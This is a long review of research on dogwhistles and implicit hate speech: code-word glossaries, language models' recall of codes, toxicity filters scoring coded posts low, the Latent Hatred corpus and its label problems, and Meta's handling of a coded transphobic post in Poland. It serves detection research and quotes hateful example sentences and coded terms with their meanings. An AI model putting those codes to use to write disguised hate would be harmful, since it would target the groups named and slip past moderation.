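The Allen Institute for AI's *Glossary of Dogwhistles* lists milk as a dogwhistle and notes that prominent white supremacists put milk-bottle emojis in their Twitter profiles. Most of the glossary's 135 terms that stand for a group rely on an old stereotype, as "cosmopolitan" does with the idea of Jews as rootless and worldly. Only 27 are linked to the group arbitrarily or by sound, as the Operation Google words are. Another ten use the name of a person or institution to represent a whole group, such as the financier George Soros for Jews.

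Dogwhistles can also lose their coded meaning. In 1988, George H. W. Bush's presidential campaign ran an advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black man convicted of murder and rape. Mendelsohn and colleagues searched a century of congressional speeches and found that the speakers who named Horton in 1988 were very conservative. Soon afterwards, as critics attacked the advertisement as racist, the speakers who named him were more liberal, and the name stopped working as a code.

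### What GPT-3 knew

Mendelsohn and colleagues then asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to list dogwhistles. Each prompt defined the term and asked for examples, sometimes in general and sometimes for a particular target or type of speaker. A glossary entry counted as found if it appeared in any of GPT-3's answers.

GPT-3 found 153 of the 340 glossary entries, or 45%. Its recall was 69.4% for formal terms (134 of 193) but only 12.9% for online ones (19 of 147). Recall for formal terms also varied by target, from 100% for Islamophobic dogwhistles to 44.8% for transphobic ones. The triple parentheses were the only symbol in the glossary that it produced. About a third of the common suggestions that the researchers checked were wrong, often because GPT-3 gave an open conspiracy theory about a group instead of a code for it.

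In a second experiment, the researchers supplied the term and asked for its meaning. GPT-3 gave the covert meaning in 54.3% of its answers when the prompt included both a definition of dogwhistles and the word "secretly", and in 8.5% when it included neither. It did better on formal terms (56.0%) than on online ones (29.4%). It failed to recognise "Skype" and "Yahoo", among other terms, although Magu and colleagues had published a table of the code in 2017.

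Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised articles that expose certain phrases as dogwhistles. That would fit the results, since journalists and political scientists have written about "inner city" for decades and have written much less about forum slang. If so, a high recall for formal terms mostly reflects how much has been written about them, and is weak evidence that a model could spot a code nobody had yet exposed.

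### Hateful sentences with low scores

Mendelsohn and colleagues tested how dogwhistles affect a working filter, Perspective API. They took 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck, a test set by Röttger and colleagues, and filled the gap for a group's name with ordinary names, slurs or dogwhistles for Black, Jewish or transgender people. Of the resulting 7,665 sentences, those with a dogwhistle scored lower for toxicity, severe toxicity and attacks on identity than those with the group's ordinary name.

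Perspective gave sentences with antisemitic slurs lower toxicity scores on average than the same sentences with "Jew" or "Jewish", perhaps because it did not connect the slurs with any group.

Templates are artificial, and some must read oddly with a dogwhistle inserted. But *How toxic is antisemitism?* (2023) reports a similar pattern in real posts. Mihaljević and Steffen ran 3,642 German Telegram and Twitter posts from the COVID-19 pandemic through Perspective API. The median score for openly antisemitic posts was between 0.56 and 0.83, depending on what was scored. For coded ones, such as posts blaming a "financial elite" for the pandemic, it was between 0.29 and 0.53. Posts that criticised antisemitism had medians of 0.45 to 0.74 on every measure except threats. A threshold low enough to catch most coded posts would therefore have flagged a lot of counter-speech.

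Perspective misses coded words partly because it is trained to predict how an ordinary reader will react, and most readers are in the out-group that doesn't know the codes. Mihaljević and Steffen quote a comment from its public training data that mixed an antisemitic conspiracy theory with abuse of politicians. Fifty-four crowd workers gave it an average toxicity score of 0.33.

### Literal uses and disputed ones

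Loading the glossary into a filter to fix this would be a mistake. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that most entries have harmless literal meanings, which may well be more common than the coded ones. "Bankers" and "the Federal Reserve" are in the glossary because antisemites use them as code, but people who mention them are usually talking about banking. "Save the Children" is the name of an anti-poverty charity, and Oxford University Press (2024) describes how followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory adopted it as a slogan, to the charity's dismay. Some entries come from the targeted group, such as "goy", an ordinary Yiddish word for a non-Jew, and filtering for it would flag Jewish users.

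Other entries are politically contested, such as "sex-based rights", which the glossary labels transphobic, with the covert meaning that trans people threaten the rights of other women. The explanation comes from a blog post by a critic of the people who use the phrase, and the example is a tweet by the novelist J. K. Rowling. Someone who uses the phrase to mean legal protections that depend on sex can fairly object that the entry relies on an opponent's account of what they mean. Jill Stein, the American Green Party's presidential candidate in 2016, had reason to make a similar complaint. She used the phrase "big pharma" in an answer about vaccines, and people across the internet called her an anti-vaxxer even though she had said that she thought vaccines worked.

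This objection has force because the accusation is so hard to answer. People will deny a hidden meaning whether or not they intended it. The term "dog whistle" has itself become an accusation. Quillette's *Whistling in the Dark* (2023) traces it to a remark that people hear things in survey questions that the researchers do not. An early case of this came twelve years after that remark, when Tony Wright, a journalist in Australia, used it to criticise the prime minister, John Howard.

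The objection doesn't rule out coded appeals, and nobody seriously disputes what "Skype" meant in the 4chan posts. It does suggest that a contested phrase is a reason to read the rest of a post before judging it. Mihaljević and Steffen's annotators worked roughly this way, and typically did not label a text antisemitic on the basis of one code word alone.

Mendelsohn and colleagues point out that some people also write in code to avoid censorship by authoritarian governments, and that marginalised groups may do so for their own safety. A program that treated obscure language as suspicious in itself would expose these people.

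People also use coded language in ordinary settings where less is at stake, such as restaurant reviews. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, studied Chinese-language reviews on Google Maps, where some customers hide complaints in friendly-looking reviews because open criticism can bring retaliation. They collected 900 coded reviews and tested whether language models could tell them from uncoded ones. GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, all from 2025, had F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.78. Although these models are newer than GPT-3 and had a definition and examples in the prompt, they still missed some coded reviews and flagged some uncoded ones.

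### Sorting coded from literal uses

Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, treated telling coded uses from literal ones as a problem of word senses, like deciding whether "bank" means a lender or the side of a river. They searched Reddit comments and more than a century of speeches in Congress for the glossary's terms and got about 7.1 million matches. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4 to sort a random sample of 100,000 into coded and literal uses.

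The researchers gave GPT-4 a dogwhistle, its coded meaning and ten sentences containing the term, and asked it to pick out the coded uses. Seeing the sentences together was meant to make coded and ordinary uses easier to tell apart. The researchers ran each set of ten three times and kept only the answers that were the same in every run, which left 16,550 coded examples covering 298 dogwhistles.

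This method's precision was about 96% on a small hand-labelled test with 13 terms, and 85.3% when Kruk and colleagues checked 400 examples from the finished collection. Some of the errors were dogwhistles with a different hidden meaning from the one in the glossary. For instance, the glossary lists "terrorists" as Islamophobic, but some Reddit users meant liberals. Counting these cases as correct raises the precision to 89.4%.

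Most of the remaining errors involved people discussing the code. In 2001 Representative Cynthia McKinney warned that Muslims feared a "terrorist campaign" would become a war on Islam. GPT-4 rightly linked "terrorist" with hostility to Muslims, but McKinney was objecting to that hostility. Kruk and colleagues note that scholars disagree about whether a dogwhistle has to be intentional. A moderator who thinks it does needs to know the speaker's purpose, which may not be clear from one sentence.

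The method trades recall for precision, so it is better suited to collecting examples than to screening a platform. It also has to be given the code. In a separate test of 100 sentences, half of them with dogwhistles, the models had to find and explain the dogwhistle without that help. Google's Gemini gave the right definition most often, with an accuracy of 73.5%. Crowd workers, who could choose from a list of options, scored 47.3%, which suggests that human moderators from outside the in-group may need help more than the software does.

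### The private language of extremist forums

Some communities produce new terms much faster than a glossary can record them. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) collected 19.4 million posts from Stormfront, a forum for white supremacists, and Incels, a forum for men who blame women for their lack of a sexual partner. Experts on these groups judged 3,050 candidate words from each forum and accepted 1,401 from Incels and 399 from Stormfront as in-group language.

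Llama 3.3 was the best of seven language models at recognising such words, with an F1 of 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront. Much of the gap exists because incels attach "-cel" and a few other pieces to almost anything, so a model can recognise a new word by its parts. Without those words, the Incels score was 71.0%.

Llama 3.3 defined 44.7% of the Incels terms correctly when the prompt contained only the word and a definition of in-group language, and 90.3% when it contained fuller instructions and ten posts that used the word. For Stormfront terms, it got 73.5% right with ten posts, hardly better than with one. De Kock and colleagues think this is because Stormfront relies more on acronyms and symbols, whose meaning a reader can't guess from the surrounding sentence.

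These numbers are encouraging for a moderator who has a strange word and many posts containing it. They also mean that a model judging a single post, with no examples, is in a much worse position. An in-group word doesn't prove that a post is hateful. Incels use their slang to discuss diet and exercise, so a filter that treated the vocabulary as hate speech would remove many posts about fitness.

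De Kock and colleagues also trained an existing language model further on the forum posts before teaching it to classify. Stormfront posts improved its detection of hate speech against immigrants, and Incels posts improved its detection of misogyny. Developers often remove toxic text from training data so that a model won't produce it, but a model never trained on such text is poorly prepared to recognise it.

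### Finding codes that nobody has listed

*Determining Code Words in Euphemistic Hate Speech Using Word Embedding Networks* (Magu and Luo, 2018) describes a method that starts from a known code word and looks for unknown ones that people use in similar ways. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) provides a benchmark for this kind of search. A program receives a large set of posts and a fifth of the dogwhistles known to occur in them, and has to find the rest. The benchmark has three sets of posts: about 16,000 from Reddit, all containing a dogwhistle; about 300,000 from Gab, a social network popular with the far right; and 7 million tweets.

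Because a person has to check every suggestion, Sasse and colleagues used a score that gives precision (P) more weight than recall (R):

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

One older method represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, then suggests the words whose numbers are closest to those of known dogwhistles. On a scale of 0 to 100, its best scores were 5.91 on Reddit, 2.47 on Twitter and 1.86 on Gab. On Twitter, it found about two of roughly 140 hidden terms and made more than 30 wrong suggestions for each right one.

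Sasse and colleagues' own system, EarShot, compares whole posts. It turns each post into an embedding and, for each post that contains a known dogwhistle, finds the most similar post. Then either a language model lists the dogwhistles in those similar posts, or a program that uses less computing power filters the posts and extracts their key phrases. EarShot improved on the older methods by 2 to 20 points, depending on the set of posts. The gain is large, but the older methods scored very low, and even the biggest improvement leaves the score below 30.

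The benchmark may score all these programs somewhat too low, because its answer key lists only dogwhistles that researchers already know. A program that found a new one would lose points for it. Only a person who read the posts and knew the community well enough to understand them could tell that the program was right.

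## Hate without a marker word: the Latent Hatred corpus

Some hateful posts contain neither a slur nor a code word. Writers can suggest that a group is dangerous, stupid or unwelcome using words that no hate-speech glossary would include, such as "coincidence" or "again". ElSherief and colleagues collected thousands of such tweets in the Latent Hatred corpus, which researchers still use to test detectors of implicit hate.

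### Removing every listed word

ElSherief and colleagues started from the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil rights organisation that tracks hate groups. They took the eight largest ideological clusters on its 2019 list, including white nationalists, neo-Nazis, the Ku Klux Klan, anti-Muslim groups and Black separatists. In each cluster they chose the three groups whose Twitter accounts had the most followers, and collected everything those accounts posted from January 2015 to December 2017. They then cut down the resulting 4,748,226 tweets in three steps:

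1. They worked out which 25 nouns, adjectives and hashtags were most typical of each ideology, and kept only tweets that contained one of them. For the anti-Muslim accounts, "sharia" was one.
2. They ran HateSonar, a classifier from Davidson and colleagues' work on the Hatebase tweets, and threw out everything it called offensive.
3. They threw out any remaining tweet with a term from Hatebase or from NoSwear, an online list of swear words.

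A filter that used the same two lists would catch almost none of the remaining tweets. The corpus is therefore a good test of whether a detector can do more than match words. But it can't show how much hate speech a word list would miss on a real platform, because the researchers had already removed the tweets those lists would have caught.

### Six forms

ElSherief and colleagues divided implicit hate into six forms, which covered 98.6% of the implicit tweets they first labelled.

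White grievance presents the majority as the real victim of racism. *Latent Hatred* gives the example "Black lives matter and white lives don't? Sounds racist," which treats a complaint about racism as racist. To see the hostility, a reader must know that "Black lives matter" is a protest slogan and notice that nobody had said white lives don't matter.

The "incitement to violence" category covers more than direct calls for violence. It includes boasting about the unity and power of one's own group, and praising hate groups or their ideas. For example, "Hitler was Germany – Germans shall rise again!" contains no call to action. The word "again" is alarming only to a reader who remembers what Germany did under Hitler, and to whom.

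Inferiority language implies that one group is worth less than another. "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white" contains no derogatory word. The reader has to infer that white people make places good and that other people make them worse.

The meaning of the irony example, "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans", depends on who wrote it. ElSherief and colleagues knew that it came from a hate group, and read it as a complaint that Disney hires only foreigners, by which the group meant people who aren't white. A trade unionist annoyed about outsourcing could have written the same sentence.

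The stereotypes and misinformation category covers posts that tie a group to crime, terrorism or some other bad trait, as well as Holocaust denial. One tweet asked whether someone could tell Black people in Chicago to stop killing one another before the city "becomes Detroit". The reader has to recognize that the question is rhetorical, know what Detroit stands for in such talk, and notice that the writer treats murder as a racial trait.

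Threats include attacks on people's rights and opportunities as well as their safety, as in "All immigration of non-whites should be ended." Readers need hardly any inference to understand this, since the target and the demand are both explicit. Another tweet in the corpus, labeled as a stereotype, says that Muslims "are always wanting to kill someone", which most people would call openly hostile.

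*Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) points out that researchers usually call abuse implicit if it has no slur or swear word, although how implicit something seems is highly subjective. The Latent Hatred corpus therefore mixes remarks that a reader must decode with plain statements that use ordinary words. A detector could do fairly well on the plain statements and still be poor at decoding the other remarks.

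### How far the labels can be trusted

In the first round of labelling, the crowd workers' instructions quoted Lee Atwater, a Republican strategist, on how politicians had moved from slurs to abstractions such as "states' rights". The workers saw each tweet's text but not its author. By majority vote, they labelled 4,909 tweets as implicit hate, 933 as explicit hate and 13,291 as not hateful.

Sorting the implicit tweets into the six forms fell to the three trained research assistants, because crowd workers agreed on it less than 30% of the time. The assistants' overall kappas on two shared batches, 0.61 and 0.55, hide large differences between the forms:

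| Form | Kappa after training | Kappa halfway | Tweets at first | Tweets after expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White grievance | 0.61 | 0.63 | 1,455 | 1,538 |
| Incitement | 0.63 | 0.53 | 1,176 | 1,269 |
| Stereotypes | 0.67 | 0.55 | 1,032 | 1,133 |
| Inferiority | 0.47 | 0.41 | 241 | 863 |
| Irony | 0.40 | 0.31 | 134 | 797 |
| Threats | 1.00 | 0.66 | 57 | 666 |

The perfect score for threats means little because threats were so rare at first that a batch of 150 tweets would have contained about two. The low scores for irony and inferiority are also based on few tweets, but they stayed low in both batches.

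Apart from these shared batches, each assistant labelled a separate part of the collection alone, so most of the fine-grained labels reflect one person's judgment. A second trained reader would often have labelled irony differently, and a model that disagrees with an irony label may be no worse than that reader.

The assistants also decided that 756 of the 4,909 tweets the crowd had labeled hateful (15%) weren't hateful at all. These tweets may still count as hateful in the corpus. *Cracking the Code* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists 7,100 implicit tweets in the version it used. All 4,909 crowd-labeled tweets plus those added in the later expansion come to 7,102, and the near match is probably not a coincidence.

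ElSherief and colleagues expanded the corpus to even out the classes. They trained a classifier on the first labels, ran it over 364,300 unlabelled tweets, and had the assistants check 1,800 of its suggestions for each of the three rarest forms. They also added posts from two existing collections, the Gab Hate Corpus and Social Bias Frames. Two more annotators then wrote down whom each implicit tweet attacked and what it implied.

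Agreement on implicit hate is low in Persian too. Three native speakers labelled each of the 10,000 tweets in *ParsHate*. Their kappa was 0.69 on whether a tweet was hateful, but only 0.51 on implicit hate. They had to discuss about 16% of the implicit tweets to settle the label, compared with 6% of the explicit ones.

The Persian annotators disagreed for two main reasons. Kappa was lowest, at 0.43, for allusions to politics or history, which some annotators recognised and others didn't. For sarcasm, where kappa was 0.55, they understood the joke but differed on whether it was hateful or just critical. Annotators can look up an allusion they miss, but more knowledge won't settle whether a joke goes too far.

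In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, Brook and Markov (2025) also found "a substantial number" of doubtful labels in the English corpus while checking their own system's errors. One tweet, with the hashtag #swrm, called Berlin "the new Jerusalem" because more and more Israeli Jews were moving to Germany. The corpus labels it a hateful stereotype, but Brook and Markov thought it was probably just a link to a news story.

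The original label is defensible, though. ElSherief and colleagues' analysis of each ideology's vocabulary lists #swrm among the five hashtags most typical of the neo-Nazi accounts. If a neo-Nazi posted the tweet, its news would be a warning. But the crowd workers couldn't see who had posted it, and neither could Brook and Markov. When Brook and Markov asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for background, the response was a guess that the hashtag meant a German broadcaster.

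The corpus also assigns each tweet only one form of implicit hate, although many fit several. Brook and Markov cite a tweet telling "#aryan men & women" to rise up or see the white race disappear. The corpus classes it as white grievance, but it could equally be classed as incitement.

### What the detectors scored

ElSherief and colleagues tested several detectors on telling implicit hate from harmless tweets. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and those for the models they trained are averages over five runs:

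| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateSonar | 39.9 | 48.6 | 43.8 |
| Perspective API | 50.1 | 61.3 | 55.2 |
| Best word-count model | 61.4 | 67.7 | 64.4 |
| BERT | 72.1 | 66.0 | 68.9 |
| BERT with extra training text | 67.8 | 73.2 | 70.4 |
| The same, plus Wikidata | 67.6 | 72.3 | 69.9 |
| The same, plus ConceptNet | 68.6 | 70.0 | 69.3 |

Perspective's F1 of 55.2 is only slightly better than a program would get by flagging every tweet. Just over a third of the tweets were hateful, so that program would score a little over 50. HateSonar scored below that, but the test was unfair to it because ElSherief and colleagues had already used HateSonar to remove the tweets it classified as offensive.

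The word-count model learned from the frequencies of single words and short phrases in the labelled tweets. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, represents each word according to the words around it. After fine-tuning, it was clearly more precise than the word-count model. The researchers created extra training text by translating tweets into Russian and back, which changed the wording but roughly kept the meaning. This raised recall by seven points and lowered precision by about four.

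Much of the hostility in these tweets depends on facts about the world, so the researchers also tried giving the classifier some. They matched words in each tweet to entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts, or ConceptNet, a network of everyday concepts. They then averaged the numerical representations of these entries and gave the result to the classifier along with BERT's own representation of the tweet. Neither source helped. ElSherief and colleagues concluded that a detector may need to reason about how the people and groups in a tweet relate to one another. An average of entries can't represent those relationships, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether background knowledge would help in a better form.

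Brook and Markov's results suggest that adding background knowledge helps a little. With a different classifier, ConceptNet raised macro F1 from 72 to 74. A program that linked names to Wikipedia articles lowered the score to 70. For a tweet about Donald Trump, the program fetched the definition of a trump card. Their best system reached 75 by having Gemini write a short background note on each whole tweet. The notes also caused new errors. One tweet warned readers what becoming a "groyper", a follower of a far-right movement, does to a person's life. The system flagged the tweet as hateful after the note described what groypers believe.

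Sorting hateful tweets into the six forms is harder. ElSherief and colleagues' best model had a macro F1 of 58.6. Brook and Markov's classifier scored 51 without any background notes, while Gemini, which they asked to sort the tweets directly, scored 26 overall and only 8 on incitement. But their prompt gave Gemini the names of the forms without definitions. The ordinary sense of "incitement" would not suggest praise for Hitler, so the low score partly reflects the odd naming.

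### What the best model missed

BERT with the extra training text failed to flag 36.3% of the incitement tweets, 29.6% of white grievance and 23.3% of stereotypes. It missed only 12.3% of inferiority language, 9.3% of irony and 5.5% of threats. The low miss rates for irony and inferiority are surprising, because human annotators agreed least on those two forms.

The three forms with low miss rates are the three that ElSherief and colleagues expanded, which probably explains the low rates. They warned that the expansion might make the task easier. Tweets that one classifier has picked out are likely to be easy for another. Posts from other collections have their own quirks. For example, ElSherief and colleagues found that 31% of the posts in Social Bias Frames are questions that lead up to a mean joke. A model could learn to recognise where a post came from without detecting the irony in it.

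To find out what the model couldn't handle, the researchers read 100 randomly chosen hateful tweets that it had missed. The shares add up to more than 100%, so some tweets must have had more than one difficulty:

| Difficulty | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How the tweet presents people or events | 25% | The headline "three Muslims convicted" |
| An unstated link between two statements | 19% | "I like him and he's white" |
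| Slang or idiom | 17% | "infrastructure is the white man's game" |
| Coded symbols | 15% | #WPWW, for "white pride world wide" |
| Irony | 15% | "hey kids, wanna replace white people" |
| Common sense about social norms | 11% | A claim that people of colour need white people, and not the reverse |
| Metaphor | 7% | A word for crossbred dogs, used of a mixed-race future |

A better glossary would help with the coded symbols, but those are only 15% of the sample. A detector that classifies one tweet at a time may be unable to catch the largest group. A court reporter could write "three Muslims convicted" about an ordinary trial. The same words become hateful when an account posts every conviction of a Muslim and no others, a pattern that isn't visible in a single tweet.

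The model also flagged too many harmless tweets that contained words such as "Jew" and "Black", the same bias that Dixon and colleagues found in toxicity classifiers. It misclassified discussion of diversity as white grievance and controversial topics such as war as incitement, and it treated "wealth" as a sign of inferiority language. Removing swear words from a dataset doesn't stop a classifier from relying on single words, because it can use the names of groups instead.

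### Other ways to divide implicit hate

The six forms are different kinds of thing. Irony is a way of speaking, a stereotype is a belief, and a threat is an act, so a sarcastic remark that repeats a stereotype to intimidate someone fits all three. Wei and colleagues criticise the scheme for having no single criterion, which they say makes it hard to apply to other datasets. Later researchers have proposed several alternatives.

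Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021), in *Implicitly Abusive Language*, tried to group posts by what a program would need to recognise them. They sorted 2,500 abusive posts by hand, 500 from each of five older datasets. None of the posts contained a word from a list of abusive words. On average, 15.0% portrayed a group as criminals or wrongdoers, 12.4% used another stereotype and 8.7% were jokes. Calls for action, dehumanising language, euphemisms, rhetorical questions, comparisons and sarcasm each made up less than 3%. Another 14.5% contained abusive words that were not on the list. The researchers couldn't assign 23.9% to any type, partly because many posts made sense only with a missing picture or link.

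They separated accusations of crime from other stereotypes because an accusation of crime can be aimed at any group, while other stereotypes depend on the target. "They are looting old people's homes" is an attack whichever group "they" are, but "They belong in the kitchen" is an attack on women and makes little sense about Jews. A program could therefore detect accusations of crime by looking for a fairly stable set of verbs, such as "steal" and "scheme", next to the name of any group. To detect other stereotypes, it needs to know which ones people hold about which group.

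Wiegand and colleagues argued for a smaller dataset for each type of implicit abuse rather than a single large one, with harmless examples chosen to resemble the abusive ones. A dataset on accusations, for instance, would also contain posts in which Muslims criticise somebody, so that a classifier couldn't succeed by treating the word "Muslim" as a sign of abuse. Social Bias Frames shows why such examples are needed, since 93.8% of its posts that mention Jews are abusive.

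Harmless posts can also repeat an abusive claim word for word. Wiegand and colleagues sampled 50 tweets containing the statement that homosexuality is unnatural, and in 76% of them the writer was reporting the claim and clearly opposed it. They suggested training classifiers on the abusive clause alone, so that the disapproving words around it don't confuse the training. A classifier trained this way may recognize the claim, but a moderator still has to determine whether the writer agrees with it.

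Wei and colleagues divide implicit hate by its wording into six "codetypes": irony, metaphor, pun, idiom, abbreviation and argot (the private vocabulary of a community). They drew candidate devices from works on Chinese rhetoric and new internet slang, and dropped those that had no counterpart in English or overlapped too much. Three annotators then sorted 200 posts from Chinese websites, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.43. Wei and colleagues kept the six most frequent devices, which covered about 80% of the sample.

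One example is a Chinese phrase meaning "little fairy", once a compliment for a beautiful woman, which people now often use to sneer at women. Its codetype, irony, explains how the insult works but doesn't show whether a particular use is an insult, since some people still mean the phrase kindly. Wei and colleagues say that a codetype is not in itself a sign of hate. The scheme also has no category for plain insinuation, such as the tweet about the best places to live being majority white, which contains no pun, metaphor, irony or slang.

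Wei and colleagues added descriptions of the codetypes to the input of a small Chinese version of Meta's Llama 2, and its F1 on the Latent Hatred corpus rose from 62.8 to as much as 70.3. The same method lowered the F1 of another model, Baichuan2, from 58.0 to 50.9 at best, but processing each codetype separately and averaging the results raised it to 60.7. They tried many combinations of names, explanations and examples, so the best result is likely to be partly luck.

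Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, ask what information a reader needs in order to judge a post. They give these examples of their three classes, and the last two columns show how accurately their system told hateful posts from harmless ones in the Latent Hatred corpus:

| Class | Example | Program sorts the posts | People sort the posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow: the words are enough | A remark that Black people should go back to the cotton fields | 63.7% | 67.8% |
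| Targeted: needs knowledge of a person or event | "The Atlantic is actually a big cup of bubble tea" | 81.2% | 75.3% |
| Context-dependent: needs the situation | "Look at how 'brave' she is for wearing that" | 68.1% | 70.3% |

The cotton fields count as shallow only because nearly everyone in Wang and colleagues' intended audience knows about American slavery. The bubble tea is much more obscure. Wang and colleagues suggest that it alludes either to enslaved people whom traders threw overboard or to producers who dumped milk during the Great Depression. Only the first reading is hateful. Annotators still agreed more on these classes (kappa 0.64 on the Latent Hatred corpus) than on ElSherief and colleagues' forms, although three broad classes leave less room for disagreement.

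The system sends shallow posts to a small, fast classifier and uses GPT-4 for the other two classes. Its F1 was 71.5, compared with 66.1 for GPT-4 alone. However, the fast classifier did worst on the shallow posts, which were supposed to be easy. Using the slower language-model method for those posts too raised accuracy on them from 63.7% to 71.0%.

Better sorting would not help much, since overall accuracy rose only from 69.6% to 70.1% when people assigned the posts to the classes. The same system reached between 74.7% and 91.3% on three other datasets of implicit hate, so the Latent Hatred corpus was the hardest of the four. Doubtful labels are one plausible reason, since no method can reliably match labels that people wouldn't reproduce.

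In *When Words Wear Masks*, Singhal and Joshi (2026) label hateful posts for both the writer's motive and the harm the posts may cause. A moderator could use these labels to treat a thoughtless joke differently from a deliberate campaign. But annotators must guess the motive, which is harder when a post is more indirect.

An engineer can use Wiegand and colleagues' types or Wang and colleagues' classes to decide what kind of tool a post requires. ElSherief and colleagues' forms are more useful to a moderator who has to explain why a post is harmful.

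### Old, American and from known extremists

The tweets in the corpus date from 2015 to 2017, before Twitter banned many of the accounts. Hashtags and targets have changed since then, so a high score on these tweets doesn't show that a detector can handle current ones.

Nearly all the tweets come from organised activists. ElSherief and colleagues chose these accounts because hate groups had become more active online and offered many examples of coded hostility. This was a sensible way to collect material, but a member of a hate group probably writes differently from a neighbour who complains about the family next door. Most of the harmless tweets come from the same accounts, so a classifier can't succeed just by recognising the style of a hate group. But the training data also includes few tweets in which ordinary users mention Muslims or Jews, though such tweets are common in a live feed.

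Some of the accounts may not have belonged to hate groups. The researchers matched groups to accounts by name and profile text. The most typical nouns for the neo-Nazi cluster included "bjp", "india" and "modi", which relate to Indian politics. For the Ku Klux Klan, the typical hashtags included "#opkkk" and "#hoodsoff", which the hacker collective Anonymous used in a campaign to expose Klan members. At least some tweets in that cluster seem to be by or about the Klan's opponents.

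The six forms are also American. Their 98.6% coverage applies only to the main US hate movements, and "white grievance" is about the fears of the country's white majority. In a country where almost everyone is white, similar complaints are more likely to concern religion or nationality, and a model trained on American tweets may not recognise them.

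## A platform case: the Polish curtain post that Meta left up

In April 2023 a Facebook user in Poland posted a picture of a striped curtain in blue, pink and white. Polish text on the picture read "New technology. Curtains that hang themselves." The words "spring cleaning" and a heart appeared above that line. The user's profile included the sentence "I am a transphobe". Eleven people reported the post in April and May, and Meta left it up.

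One of them appealed to the Oversight Board, which Meta created in 2020 to review its decisions about individual posts. The Board's *Post in Polish targeting trans people*, published in January 2024, is an unusually detailed public account of how a large platform handled one piece of implicit hate speech, because Meta had to answer the Board's questions. The Board found that the post welcomed the suicide of transgender people.

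### From the curtain to the message

The post names no group and contains no insult. To understand it, a reader has to do four things:

1. Recognise the colours of the transgender flag. Otherwise the picture just shows a curtain.
2. Notice the pun. "Curtains that hang themselves" could advertise a household gadget, but the words also describe suicide. Linguists who advised the Board confirmed that the Polish phrase has this double meaning.
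3. Know that transgender people have a higher risk of suicide than other people. This connects the pun to the colours and gives the joke a target.
4. Read "spring cleaning" as more than housework. The linguists explained that the phrase can also mean getting rid of unwanted things or people. Together with the heart, it expresses approval of the deaths.

The message weakens or disappears if any one of these elements is removed. If the curtain were beige, the text would be a grim pun about nobody in particular. A picture of the curtain with no text would probably come from someone who supports transgender people. Without "spring cleaning" and the heart, the post could be a transgender person's bitter joke about a real problem. The word "transphobe" in the profile makes that reading very unlikely, but it isn't a hateful word either, and many people use it to criticise hostility to transgender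 people.

A word list would have matched nothing in the post, except perhaps a phrase about suicide. A glossary of dogwhistles wouldn't have helped, because the Board's experts did not think that curtains were a recurring code for transgender people. A text-only classifier would have missed that transgender people were the target, since only the colours identify them.

### Fifteen complaints, three human reviews

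| | Number | Reviewed by a person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports, from 11 users | 12 | 2 | Post stayed up |
| Appeals to Meta | 3 | 1 | Post stayed up |

All three human reviews followed complaints under Meta's rules on suicide and self-injury, and no complaint under its hate speech rules reached a human reviewer. Meta told the Board that its reviewers could act on any violation they noticed, whichever rule the complaint cited, but the reviewer cleared the post each time.

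Meta's software selects which reports go to human reviewers. It ranks posts by how severe they seem, how widely they have spread, and how likely they are to break a rule. The first hate speech report had low scores for severity and spread, so the software closed it. It then closed the later hate speech reports as duplicates, which Meta does to keep its decisions about a post consistent. The Board accepted this practice as reasonable on a platform of this size, but pointed out that it makes a great deal depend on the first assessment. Further complaints did not raise the post's priority, although 12 reports is a lot for a post with fewer than 50 reactions.

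The severity score probably depends on what the software can detect in a post. If so, implicit hate will usually score low, because readers have to infer the worst part of it.

Meta's guidance also led the human reviewers towards the wrong decision. The company's rules protect people rather than concepts. Meta told the Board that it normally treats an attack on a flag as an attack on a concept, and that clearing the post was consistent with "a strict application of our internal guidelines". It changed its position because a concept can't hang itself, so the joke had to be about people.

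That argument is sound, but it depends on the wording of this particular joke. If the picture had shown the same curtain in a rubbish bin, with "spring cleaning" and the heart, the meaning would have been less clear. People can throw out ideas, so the user might have been rejecting a political movement or wishing a group of people gone, and a reviewer could not tell which by applying Meta's test.

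### What the Board recommended and what Meta changed

Meta removed the post after the Board took up the case. In August 2023 the company disabled the user's account, which already had several violations. The person who appealed said the user had opened a new account after an earlier suspension.

The Board still ruled on the post, because it also reviews errors Meta has admitted. It found that the post broke the hate speech rules by supporting a group's death, and the suicide rules by encouraging suicide. The sentence in the profile was a separate violation, since Meta banned users from declaring intolerance of a protected group. The Board also considered conditions in Poland, where one in five transgender people in a 2019 survey had been physically or sexually attacked in the previous five years.

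The Board thought that Meta's rules clearly covered the post and that the main problem was enforcement. It formally recommended that Meta state that its suicide policy forbids encouraging the suicide of a group as well as of a person. It also recommended that Meta tell reviewers that a flag can represent a group of people even when the picture contains no human figure.

According to Meta's *Polish Post Targeting Trans People*, the company agreed in March 2024 to the recommendation about suicide but put the new wording in its hate speech rules instead. It turned down the recommendation about flags. In its report on the second half of 2024, Meta explained that treating flags as people, without other clues, could lead it to remove legitimate speech.

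The Board's recommendation was narrower. It applied only where a post with a flag also contained an attack that broke the rules, and in the curtain post that attack was in the text. Meta's worry is more convincing for milder hostility. Its rules at the time also banned expressions of contempt for a protected group, so if a flag always represented people, "I can't stand this flag" might have counted as hate speech.

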